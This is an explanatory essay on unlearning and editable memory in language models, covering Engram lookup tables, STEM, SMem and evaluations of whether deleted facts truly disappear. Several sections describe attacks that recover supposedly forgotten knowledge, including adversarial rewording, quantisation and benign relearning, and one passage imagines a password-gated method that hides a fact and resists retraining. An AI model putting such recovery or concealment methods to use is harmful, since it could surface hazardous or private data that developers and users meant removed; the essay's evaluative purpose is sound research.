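*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek that selects rows without using the network's internal state. Engram first merges token variants, such as upper and lower case. At each token, it then uses a hash function, a fixed rule of arithmetic, to turn the last two tokens into a row number, and does the same for the last three.

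Suppose "Ana" is token 17 and "Ruiz" is token 42. A simple hash of the kind Engram uses multiplies them by fixed numbers, say 3 and 5, to get 51 and 210, then combines the results bit by bit with XOR to get 225. For a table with 101 rows, it divides 225 by 101 and takes the remainder, 23, so the model looks up "Ana Ruiz" in row 23. The calculation uses none of the trained weights, and anyone can repeat it.

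There are far more possible sequences than rows, so different phrases often share a row. Engram therefore uses several hashes, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost always have different rows in the others. With eight hashes for pairs of tokens and eight for triples, each Engram layer reads 16 rows per token and joins them end to end into one vector e.

This vector is the same wherever the phrase appears. A gate α, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of it the model uses in the present context:

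α = σ( norm(h)ᵀ · norm(W_K · e) / √d )

h_new = h + α · W_V · e

Here h is the model's running state at that token, a vector with d entries, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The function norm rescales a vector so that the average square of its entries is 1, and σ is the sigmoid function. I have left out a short convolution that mixes in gated values from a few earlier tokens.

Apart from learned scaling factors, the number inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Cheng and colleagues' main models have d = 2,560, so √d is about 51. A cosine of 0.1 opens the gate to 0.99, and a cosine of −0.1 closes it to 0.01. If "Ana Ruiz" appears in a report about a tennis player of that name, the gate can stay nearly closed.

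Engram was designed to get a better model from the same computation. Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks. Each had 26.7 billion parameters and was trained on 262 billion tokens. In one, the researchers replaced some of these blocks with an Engram memory of 5.7 billion parameters, which the model reads at layers 2 and 15 of 30. The model with Engram scored 60.4% on MMLU, compared with 57.4% for the other, and 55.9% on a set of difficult reasoning problems, compared with 50.9%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, it scored 19.4%, compared with 19.2%.

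Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table helps mainly by freeing the model's later layers for other work. If it were mainly a better store for individual facts, one would expect it to help most on PopQA. An ordinary model needs several layers to assemble a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens, while a lookup supplies the assembled name early. They found that the states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model. The trained model still depends on the table for facts, since switching the lookup off hurts its factual scores far more than its reading comprehension.

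An address that depends only on the text also lets a server fetch rows before the layer needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor that ran the model, which reduced the model's speed by at most 2.8%. Their approach, which they call conditional memory, has since spread beyond research models. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models that use it. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) also describes the DeepSeek model as using conditional memory, and places its Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, as in Cheng and colleagues' version.

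### Writing a fact into the table

Li found no public model with a trained Engram table, so Li trained four small ones, with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters. The facts to be written were mostly things a user might tell an assistant, such as "My doctor's name is Dr. Patel". The last two tokens and the last three tokens before the answer (the words before it are called the trigger) hash to about 16 rows. Li replaces the contents of those rows so that the layer makes the model more likely to output "Patel".

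The quickest way to choose the new contents is to solve

e = W_V⁺ · u

where u is the vector that the model uses to score "Patel" as the next token, and W_V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_V, the closest thing to a matrix that undoes it. The row's contribution then points towards u. This takes less than a millisecond, but the gate lets too little of the row through. With 100 facts in the table of a 339-million-parameter model, the first token of the answer was right for only 6% of them. Fifteen steps of gradient descent on each fact's rows raised this to 38%, and optimising all the rows together raised it to 68%.

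Li also checked what else a write changes. In a test of 16 facts on the largest model, gradient descent on the rows raised the gate at the trigger from 0.02 to 0.99. The internal states at every other position stayed bit-for-bit identical in every layer, because the addresses at those positions select the same rows as before and so the computation gives the same results.

The usual way to put one person's facts into a model's weights is an adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that the model applies to every input. Li trained one for each of 20 users and measured the effect on 262,000 tokens of unrelated text in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions (lower is better). The model started at 0.73. The adapters added 1.784 on average, more than tripling it, while the written rows added 0.00005. The increase from the rows presumably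 comes from places where the unrelated text contains a trigger phrase or hashes to one of the same rows.

The comparison probably overstates the rows' advantage. Li trains the adapters on the user's facts, apparently without a term to protect other text, though most of the unlearning and editing methods described earlier include one in some form. The adapters also did less harm on better models. On Li's own base model, they reduced accuracy on indirect questions for 85% of users, but on four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters they raised it on average.

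Keeping each fact at its own address takes a lot of space. A written row uses about 0.9 kilobytes per fact, or some 7,000 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for a birth city in Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

### Deleting what somebody wrote

Li's server keeps each user's rows outside the table, in a list of row numbers and contents. For every request, it saves the original rows, writes in the user's, runs the model and puts the originals back. To delete a fact, a developer removes its rows from the list. Li reports no separate deletion test, but the server in effect deletes the user's rows from the table after each request, since copying the saved numbers back unchanged restores the table exactly.

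It is harder to delete one fact cleanly when a user's rows were optimised together. "My office is in" and "My school is in" end in the same two tokens, so they share eight of their 16 rows, and joint training fits those rows to both facts. Deleting all 16 rows for the office therefore removes half the rows for the school, while keeping the shared rows leaves some influence from the deleted fact. The safest course is to recompute the user's rows from the remaining facts, which takes about 44 seconds for 100 facts at the speed Li reports. A retrained reference is therefore practical for a table of written rows, although it takes too much compute for a pretrained model.

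After a row is deleted, the lookup also can't return a similar row in its place, whereas a database that returns the closest record can. The trigger goes back to reading whatever pretraining left at that address. But deleting the row, like deleting a database record, doesn't remove what the model learned about Ana in pretraining.

### Where written facts fail

The lookup matches words, so a fact written for one phrasing may not be found with another. After Li wrote a favourite spice at "My favorite spice is", the right answer ranked only 1,400th for the prompt "I love the spice". Across four facts with five phrasings each, writing a fact at one phrasing answered half the prompts, and writing it at all five answered 100%. Deleting the fact later means deleting every copy, but whoever wrote the copies has a list of them.

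Li's models also usually failed to combine two written facts. Li stored pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the doctor works. The models recalled the individual facts 99.2% of the time. They answered 90.6% of the combined questions correctly when the question happened to end in the same words as the second fact, but only 12.9% when they had to chain the facts. An LMLM does much better on such questions because it can use the result of one lookup in the next.

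Li's remedy is an adapter shared by all users and trained on other people's facts to answer indirect questions. Over three runs, a user's rows together with this adapter answered 41% of indirect questions, compared with 7% for an adapter trained on that user's own facts. However, the shared adapter changes the weights for every input, and it added about 0.39 bits per byte on unrelated text. The written rows themselves still do no harm.

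Recall also falls as a user's table fills up. On the 339-million-parameter model, jointly optimised rows gave the right first token for 68% of 100 facts but only 35% of 1,000. Li attributes this to interference among rows that the model reads in the same pass. When each fact had private rows that Li optimised separately, recall in the best settings stayed at 98% or above for up to 1,000 facts. In practice, the server would need a way to choose which private rows to load for each question, which Li leaves to future work.

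Comparisons with ordinary retrieval are mixed. When a question used the exact words of the stored fact, searching a list of facts was nearly perfect, while the table scored 68%. On reworded questions the table scored 96.9% and the search methods 60% to 75%, but Li had already stored each fact under the anticipated rewordings. Li also reports that on a larger model, the table combined with the shared adapter outperforms retrieval once there are about 100 facts to search. In that test the table held only the user's own 34 facts, while the search covered as many as 1,000, most of them about other people, though a developer could restrict the search to the user's own list.

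For Ana's request, the most serious limit is the length of the address. "My doctor's name is Dr." works because the server loads only one user's rows, so the table doesn't need to record whose doctor it is. In "Ana Ruiz was born in", the last three tokens are "was born in", which don't include her name. If a developer wrote "Cádiz" there, the model would probably favour Cádiz as Tomás Vega's birthplace too. When Li loaded two users' facts with the same trigger wording into one table, a similar collision reduced the first user's recall from 64% to 8%. Rows written this way suit an assistant that remembers its own user much better than they suit an encyclopedia. The rows for Ana's name would be a better place for her birthplace, and Cai and colleagues edit the rows at the subject's name, but other facts about her also use those rows.

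### A learned row is not one fact

Pretraining fills an Engram table without anyone choosing what goes where. It also lacks the mask that stops an LMLM from learning the values it looks up. When an Engram model trains on "Ana Ruiz was born in Cádiz", the error at "Cádiz" changes the rows that the model has read along the way, and it changes the backbone too. If each word is one token, these are the addresses involved:

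| Token | Last two tokens | Last three tokens | Other text that reads some of the same rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | Ana Ruiz | (previous word) Ana Ruiz | anything about Ana or her namesakes |
| was | Ruiz was | Ana Ruiz was | sentences about other people called Ruiz |
| born | was born | Ruiz was born | most sentences about a birth |
| in | born in | was born in | nearly every statement of a birthplace |

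With 16 rows per token in each of two layers, these four tokens read 128 rows, none of which is dedicated to Ana's birthplace. The rows for "Ana Ruiz" are also used for her occupation, so blanking them would damage whatever else the model has stored about Ana and her namesakes. The rows for "was born in" are also used for Tomás Vega, and blanking them would damage the model's sentences about anyone's birth. Neither edit would remove what is stored in the backbone.

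Hashing maps unrelated phrases to the same row. Li's tables have about 50,000 rows for each hash, so even a million different three-token sequences would share rows in groups of 20 on average. The 7.4 billion tokens used to train Li's largest model must contain many more such sequences. Cheng and colleagues' examples also show that the model uses the table for more than facts. The gate opened strongly at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales", but also at the end of "By the way".

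Cai and colleagues write that the lookup "is determined by n-grams rather than facts", where an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. They identify three resulting problems for editing such a table. Two edits may need conflicting changes to a shared row, rephrasing a question may lead the model to read rows that the edit didn't change, and changing a common row may alter unrelated answers. Deleting a learned fact would run into the last two problems even if no other edits were made.

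### Swapping Spain for Germany

Learned rows can still hold, or at least select, a great deal of knowledge about one thing. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, describe a design that gives every token in the vocabulary its own row in certain layers, with no hashing and no sequences. A STEM layer replaces one of the three matrices in a modern feed-forward layer with a table U:

y = W_d · ( s(W_g · x) ⊙ U[t] )

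Here t is the current token and U[t] is its row. The matrices W_g and W_d are ordinary shared weights, s is a smooth function that maps most negative numbers close to zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The context affects the result through x, but the row depends only on the token.

In their main demonstration, Sadhukhan and colleagues gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of Spain. They left the prompt unchanged but made the STEM layers read the rows for "Germany" at the token "Spain", and the model wrote about Berlin instead of Madrid. Swapping names with different numbers of tokens requires padding or averaging. With that adjustment, replacing the rows for "United States of America" with those for "Czech Republic" produced a paragraph about Prague, and using the rows for "California" produced one about Sacramento.

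These are worked examples, not a measured success rate, but they are striking because the rows outweighed the word "Spain", which the backbone processed throughout. They don't show that the row for Germany contains the fact that Berlin is Germany's capital. Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the rows as addresses that select information from W_d, which every token shares. If they are right, a developer who blanked Germany's row would remove the usual route to "Berlin" but leave the information in W_d, where another route might still reach it. Guo and colleagues raised the same worry about edits to ordinary weights.

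Even if the row did contain the facts, it would contain those about Germany's language, neighbours and football team as well as its capital, and the swap would change all of them together. STEM would also work less well for Ana than Engram does, because her name has at least two tokens and she shares their rows with every other Ana or every other Ruiz.

### Rows that the model fills as it reads

A model can also use facts from its prompt, but these are hard to remove in an ordinary transformer. To avoid repeating work, the transformer caches internal vectors for every token it has read. Each token's vectors depend on everything before it, so if Ana's interview comes early in a long conversation, the cached vectors for all the later text may contain information from it. Removing the interview properly requires recomputing the vectors for all of that later text.

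Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, avoid this with a design called SMem. It divides the text into blocks, and an encoder turns each block into rows without access to any other block. A second part of the network, the reader, processes the current block using the rows of earlier ones. Unlike updates in training, later rows don't depend on earlier ones, so deleting a block's rows leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the encoder had never processed that block.

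The guarantee follows from how the parts connect, so it holds for any weight values. Wang and Liu checked it by making edits in 100 random orders, and every order produced identical memories and outputs. Deleting a block and then generating text was 8.5 times faster than recomputing the later text when the memory held 512 blocks, and 452 times faster when it held 4,096. Those lengths are 32 and 256 times what the models trained on, so the figures measure computation time and don't show that the system is useful at those lengths.

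SMem predicts text about as accurately as a transformer that encodes word order the same way. On models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than that of such a transformer of the same size. Rotary encoding, which most current language models use, gave transformers a lead of 7.4% to 8.5% over SMem at the two smaller sizes where Wang and Liu tested it. A version of SMem with rotary encoding closed 29% to 59% of that gap.

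Deleting a block exactly can still leave the fact, or an older version of it, in other blocks. When Wang and Liu planted the same key in two blocks with different values, the model usually returned the value from the nearer block. If a user corrects Ana's birthplace and someone later deletes the correction, the model may well go back to the older answer. And if the assistant has already written "Ana, who comes from Cádiz" further down the conversation, deleting the interview leaves that sentence in its own block.

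## Is an unlearned fact gone or only hidden?

Wang and Liu could verify a deletion in SMem by comparing the memory with one that had never held the block. A developer who has unlearned a fact from pretrained weights has nothing to compare them with, so researchers test the deletion by trying to recover the fact. They ask for it in other ways, round the weights to fewer digits, or train the model a little further. If the fact returns and the test couldn't have supplied it, the model still held it. If it doesn't return, another test might still recover it.

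### Asking in other ways

Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU's fictitious authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Four change the model's weights or internal states: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two leave the model unchanged and add either trained vectors or examples with wrong answers to the prompt. The prompt methods fell below a forget quality of 0.01 when the researchers increased the number of forgotten authors from two to twenty, so they tested the attack only on the other four.

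It used 40 questions about two authors the model was supposed to have forgotten. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role-play and multiple choice, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model, which had learned the right answers, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate (%) |
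|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

RMU had the highest recovery rate and the lowest forget quality. For the three methods with near-perfect forget quality, the attack still recovered 73% to 75%, not far below the rate without unlearning. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a post by the same researchers about the study on Microsoft Research's blog, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The gap is real, but it is probably smaller than these rates suggest.

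One reason is that the automatic judge can count a wrong answer as a recovery. A human reader agreed with it on seven of ten replies, and in two of the three disagreements the judge had counted a recovery that hadn't happened. In one of those two, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. In TOFU they are a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the reply 0.739. The judge's scores closely follow word overlap with the right answer (the correlation is 0.924), and a wrong answer can overlap a good deal, as when "Ana Ruiz was born in Bilbao" shares five of its six words with the right answer.

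The retries also help a model that is only guessing. Some questions ask for an author's gender, which a guess gets right about half the time, so at least one of four independent guesses would be right about 94% of the time.

Most importantly, Gupta and colleagues report no recovery rate for a model that never saw the two authors. Their main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives an author's birthplace as Kuwait City, but the author is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so a model that had never read about him might well have guessed the same. Other replies are harder to attribute to guessing. The NPO model repeated a whole sentence about how another author's style came from his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology. Some of the facts were clearly still in the model, but we can't tell how many without that comparison.

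The researchers also translated the questions into seven languages, without adversarial rewording, and counted only 2.95% of the replies as leaks. The results are suspiciously uniform. The German rate was 10% for all four methods, and the rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were all zero. The researchers again measured leaks by word overlap, so if the models replied in Arabic and the reference answers were in English, even a correct reply would have scored close to zero.

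Ren and colleagues describe several other studies with similar results. In one, a model that had unlearned TOFU authors by gradient ascent gave the right answer when researchers supplied only part of the original question. In another, an automatic search for strings to append to the question recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge. In a third, researchers combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author, and the model failed on both. Ignorance of the forgotten author wouldn't explain the failure on the retained one. This suggests that the model still recognises the forgotten author and that the name triggers bad answers, though it doesn't prove that the forgotten answer is still in the weights.

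### Rounding the weights

Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight and run it with 8 or 4 to save memory. This rounding is called quantisation. With N bits, a weight can take only 2^N values, and if these are evenly spaced, the step between them is about

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights in the group being rounded.

Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning raises a weight from 0.12 to 0.14. Both numbers round to 0.1, so the update disappears. An update smaller than half the gap between allowed values is certain to disappear only if the original weight was exactly on an allowed value. A weight that rises from 0.149 to 0.151 crosses the midpoint, and rounding turns a change of 0.002 into a change of 0.1. If the original weights are spread evenly between allowed values, an update of size δ, smaller than the gap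 Δ, changes the rounded weight with probability δ/Δ.

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning, and proposed making larger changes to only the parts of the model that matter most for the forgotten text. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much the weights changed when a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on BBC news articles, unlearned some of them by gradient difference. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights didn't change at all. Adjacent 4-bit values were 0.268 apart, so an average-sized change had about one chance in 9,000 of altering a weight's rounded value. After rounding to 4 bits, the original and unlearned models had the same value for practically every weight.

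That step is larger than it would be in practice, because Mishra and Mehreen calculated it from a single range for the whole model. Practical methods give each row or small block of weights its own range. For a block with weights from −0.05 to 0.05, the 4-bit step is about 0.006, and the average update has about one chance in 210 of surviving, so most of the unlearning would still disappear.

The same thing happened with the practical rounding methods used to test the models' answers. The scores below measure word overlap with the right answers to questions about the articles, so they should be low for forgotten articles and high for retained ones.

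| Model | Forgotten, 16-bit | Forgotten, 4-bit | Retained, 16-bit | Retained, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4 | 54.4 | 53.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 24.3 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| QUAIL, lowest 4-bit score on forgotten articles | 20.5 | 47.4 | 12.7 | 45.6 |
| QUAIL, version its authors highlight | 54.7 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

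Rounding restored most of what gradient difference had removed, along with the knowledge it had destroyed by accident. Only the deletions made by plain gradient ascent remained after rounding, but that method had left the model unable to answer anything.

QUAIL is Mishra and Mehreen's defence. It adds a penalty whenever one of the model's raw output scores for a forgotten text is too close to its original value:

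penalty = average over tokens k of max(0, m − |z′_k − z_k|)

Here z_k and z′_k are the raw scores for token k before and after unlearning, and m is a margin of 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen claim that the penalty preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their table doesn't support this. The best version scores 47.4 on the forgotten articles, hardly better than 49.5 without the penalty, and the highlighted version had barely forgotten anything before rounding. The penalty also seems badly matched to the problem, because billions of weight changes, each too small to survive rounding, can together change the scores a lot. Adding 0.5 to every score would also reduce the penalty to zero without changing any probabilities.

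Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They kept the model's weights frozen in a 4-bit format and did the unlearning in an adapter of 13.6 million extra weights. They then simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter. In a separate check, they merged the adapter into the model and rounded the result with standard software. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 400 TOFU questions to be forgotten, except in the last column. The SalUn method changes only the most influential weights.

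| Method | Adapter, before → after simulated 4-bit | Merged, before rounding | Merged, 8-bit | Merged, 4-bit | Accuracy on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8 → 26.2 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 52.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 → 15.1 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 51.0 |
| SalUn | 1.1 → 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 54.1 |
| DurableUn's defence | 4.0 → 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The simulation shows a large recovery, but real 4-bit rounding of the merged model made the forgotten answers rarer. Khan and Sohel therefore limit their claim to models that keep the adapter separate. The difference may arise because rounding takes a model back towards its state before its last small changes. Mishra and Mehreen's model already knew the articles before those changes. If Khan and Sohel's adapter held the TOFU facts as well as the unlearning, rounding could have weakened both. The model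 learned Ana's birthplace in pretraining, so it would already know that fact before unlearning, as Mishra and Mehreen's model knew the articles.

However, the only pretrained facts in Khan and Sohel's tests point the other way. After gradient ascent on questions about ten historical figures, such as Einstein and Darwin, simulated 4-bit rounding reduced accuracy from 11% to 3%. The 8-bit simulation probably went wrong. Every method scored exactly zero in it, including NPO, which hadn't unlearned the facts and scored 63.6% before rounding and 61.3% at 4 bits, and 8-bit rounding should do less damage than 4-bit. Khan and Sohel conclude from these zeros that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but the merged models recovered some answers at 8 bits.

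DurableUn's defence computes the forgetting loss twice, on the weights θ and on a rounded copy Q(θ):

L = −L_forget(θ) − α · L_forget(Q(θ)) + λ · L_retain(θ)

L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary training losses on the forget and retain sets, α sets the weight of the rounded copy, and λ protects the retained facts. With α at 1.5 or more, the forgotten facts stayed forgotten at every precision, but the model's accuracy on the retained facts fell from about 52% to 4.5%, so it had lost them about as thoroughly as the facts it was meant to forget. With α at 1, it kept 31.7% of the retained facts but still answered 27.5% of the questions about the facts it was meant to forget before rounding. Khan and Sohel call the defence an existence proof rather than a system ready for use.

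They also argue that no method can forget well, keep other facts and survive 4-bit rounding at once. They reason that if a small change to the weights raises the forgetting loss a lot, the loss must be steep somewhere along the way, so another small change could lower it again. But rounding may not move the weights in that direction. One of their own SalUn runs also meets all three conditions, with 1.3% on the forgotten facts, 56.4% on the retained ones and 4.4% on the forgotten ones after rounding. Two repeats narrowly missed the last condition, so meeting all three seems difficult, but the successful run shows that it is possible.

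The advice to test a model at the precision at which people will run it is sound. A regulator may approve a 16-bit model while the company serves a 4-bit one, and anyone who downloads an open model can round its weights without knowing what the developer tried to delete.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Retraining a model on the facts it was supposed to forget is a poor test of whether they are gone, because the training text contains the answers. If the model answers "Cádiz" after being trained on "Ana Ruiz was born in Cádiz", it may have recovered an old memory or learned the fact again. It can help to compare its learning speed with that of a model that never knew the fact, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean, but this requires a second model.

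Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found a way to avoid this in 2024, which Roger describes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. They collect facts that are unrelated to one another, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on some and test it on the rest. Suppose a developer has deleted the birthplaces of 100 people, and an evaluator retrains the model on 80 of them, including Tomás Vega's. The model can't work out Ana's birthplace from learning that Tomás was born in Lugo. If there are 200 equally likely cities, a model without the other 20 birthplaces should have a 1 in 200 chance of getting each one right, for an expected total of 0.1 correct answers, however long the retraining lasts. If it gets 12 right, the information must have been in its weights already, and the retraining only taught it to try to answer again.

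Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts: the years of major events, questions from different MMLU subjects, WMDP questions with overlapping facts removed, and random birthdays for invented names. They first fine-tuned the model on the birthdays; the other sets tested what it had learned in pretraining. They tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. After retraining, none of the methods came close to halving the accuracy on the held-out facts, even at strengths that began to damage the model. Roger concludes that these methods are much closer to teaching a model to refuse than to removing information. Some newer combinations of methods, including ones that use Minor Component Unlearning, do far better in a similar test.

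The test works only if the facts are independent, which is hard to guarantee for anything other than random birthdays. Retraining can also improve guessing. On WMDP, for example, it could teach a model to choose the longest option (a shortcut O'Brien and colleagues found) without teaching it any biology. The safest control is to apply the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts and compare the two models' scores.

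A model could also pass the retraining test with the fact still in its weights. A commenter under Roger's post imagines an unlearning method that hides a fact unless the prompt contains a password, and also makes the model resist further training. According to the same discussion, researchers have broken existing methods of resisting further training with ordinary changes to the training set-up, so an evaluator should try several kinds of retraining before accepting that a fact has gone.

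### The form of the question

Training an unlearned model on text with no apparent connection to the forgotten facts can bring them back, which researchers call benign relearning. Khan and Sohel briefly trained their unlearned models on 200 general instructions unrelated to TOFU. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 43.6% in the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 1.1% to 22.2% in the one unlearned with SalUn. Accuracy fell to zero in the model using DurableUn's defence, but that model had little left to recover.

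An earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that unlearned facts return most strongly when the model is trained on text about the same topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that BLUR's sets of related text were larger, so the model trained on them for more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For trivia about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as text about the characters.

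They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To measure it, they counted the single-character changes d needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

"Born in Cádiz" and "born in Lugo" have the same form but name different cities. Ignoring capitals, five character changes turn the first phrase, which has 13 characters, into the second, so their similarity is 1 − 5/13, or about 0.62.

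Yoon and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tested whether it could supply their full names after retraining on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. The second set restored more names for all three unlearning methods they tried. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set restored names within a few training steps, while the first restored none.

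The explanation starts from how gradient ascent treats a sentence. In "The author's full name is Ana Ruiz", only the last two words identify anyone, but the loss penalises the whole sentence. Yoon and colleagues compared the two parts with a ratio:

loss ratio = average loss on the standard wording ÷ average loss on the name

If unlearning raises the loss to 8 on the answer's standard wording and to 2 on the name, the ratio of the two losses is 4, and the model has mostly lost the ability to begin the answer. In tests, this ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Training on the same kind of question about other people restores the opening words, and the model can then produce the name.

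Their remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many forms before unlearning, so that most of the effect does not fall on one standard wording. With gradient ascent, this kept the ratio close to 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer came back when the researchers retrained the model on questions in the original form. It also did less harm to performance on the retained authors, where the average score was 0.31 rather than 0.16, though both are low. The remedy takes little extra work and addresses the cause they found. It would be more convincing if the names also stayed hidden after retraining on the new forms, since an attacker could paraphrase questions too.

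This kind of retraining can also test a single deletion. Deeb and Roger's design needs a batch of deleted facts, some to train on and some to hold out, but Ana has asked for only one deletion. An evaluator could train the model on the birthplaces of people who never asked for deletion, then ask it where Ana was born.

### Recovery or re-teaching

Some attacks on unlearned models supply the fact themselves. The clearest example leaves the weights alone but adds vectors to the input and trains them until the model produces the right answer. Ren and colleagues report that such vectors can make a model state things it has never seen. A single vector can easily hold an answer, since it contains thousands of numbers and choosing one of 200 cities takes only 7.6 bits of information. Whoever trains the vectors must also know the answer already. Success with this attack is therefore almost no evidence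 that a fact is still in the weights.

A commenter on Roger's post raises a subtler objection. Even if someone removed exactly what a model knew about Harry Potter, the gap left behind might be distinctive enough that a little related text would restore the knowledge. A relearning test would then wrongly indicate that the knowledge had been there all along. Roger replies that an attacker could exploit such a gap too. For example, if every fact in a model had been replaced by its opposite, an attacker would only have to notice the pattern and reverse it.

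Roger seems right about isolated facts. A gap can reveal that Ana was born in Cádiz only if something about the gap distinguishes Cádiz from the other cities, and in that case the weights still contain her birthplace in another form. The objection is stronger for connected knowledge. A person or a model that relearns half the plot of a novel can work out some of the rest without remembering it, so the held-out facts have to be independent.

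Yoon and colleagues designed their experiment for another purpose, but it is also good evidence against re-teaching. The questions about the forgotten authors contained the names the model was supposed to supply, while the questions about other authors did not. If re-teaching explained the recovery, the questions with the names should have worked better, but they worked worse. The models may have been poor at using a fact in reverse, since learning where a named author was born doesn't necessarily help with naming the author born there. Even so, the questions about other authors can't have taught the model those names.

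### When hiding a fact may be enough

When a provider keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders can't round its weights or retrain it. They can only send it questions, so the results on adversarial questions matter most for that provider. The provider may still bring unlearned facts back by accident when it compresses the model to save money or fine-tunes the next version.

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models is more exposed. It can reject training files that mention Ana Ruiz, but Yoon and colleagues note that a file asking the same kind of question about other people looks harmless, and rejecting all such files would turn away many legitimate customers. Yoon and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse were far more vulnerable to this kind of fine-tuning than unlearned models, which counts against training a model to answer "I don't know" as a form of deletion.

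Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough in many commercial uses, as long as the model doesn't give the information under the conditions its developer expects. They would prefer suppression where it meets the practical need. This seems reasonable for a company that wants its chatbot to stop quoting an outdated price list, since a determined user who extracts an old price does little harm. It is much less reasonable for weapons knowledge in a model that anyone can download, because the people of most concern are those willing to retrain the model to recover it.

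If Ana only wants the chatbot to stop telling strangers where she was born, suppressing the fact may be enough, provided that the model stays on a private server and rewording the question doesn't reveal the answer. If she objects to the company holding the information at all, suppression doesn't satisfy her request as long as its engineers could recover her birthplace by training the model for an afternoon on other people's birthplaces.

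## Can one fact be separated from the rest of the weights?

If an afternoon of training brings back Ana's birthplace, the unlearning never removed it from the weights. The methods may be changing the wrong weights, in which case better methods could succeed. Or the weights that store her birthplace may also store so many other facts that no method can remove it alone. Studies of the internals of unlearned models give strong evidence that most current methods change the wrong thing. The evidence that no method could do better is weaker, and part of it depends on a theory, which some researchers now reject, of how networks pack information.

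### Two ways to hide an answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

The researchers scored the models in two ways. In the usual test, the model picks a letter from A to D. In the other, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a log-probability of −12 and the best wrong answer −15, and unlearning lowers these to −40 and −41. The model will now hardly ever write either answer, but the right one is still more probable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de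 IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a press report on the study, the test had 1,987 questions, and 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the original model got right. On the usual test, the unlearned models' accuracy had fallen towards the level of guessing.

That count may slightly overstate how much knowledge the models retain, since O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can answer many WMDP biology questions correctly from the wording alone. The changes inside the models are more convincing evidence. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer corresponds to one of the key-value pairs that Geva and colleagues described, and its coefficient measures how strongly it fires. The researchers could use these coefficients to check which neurons had begun to fire differently.

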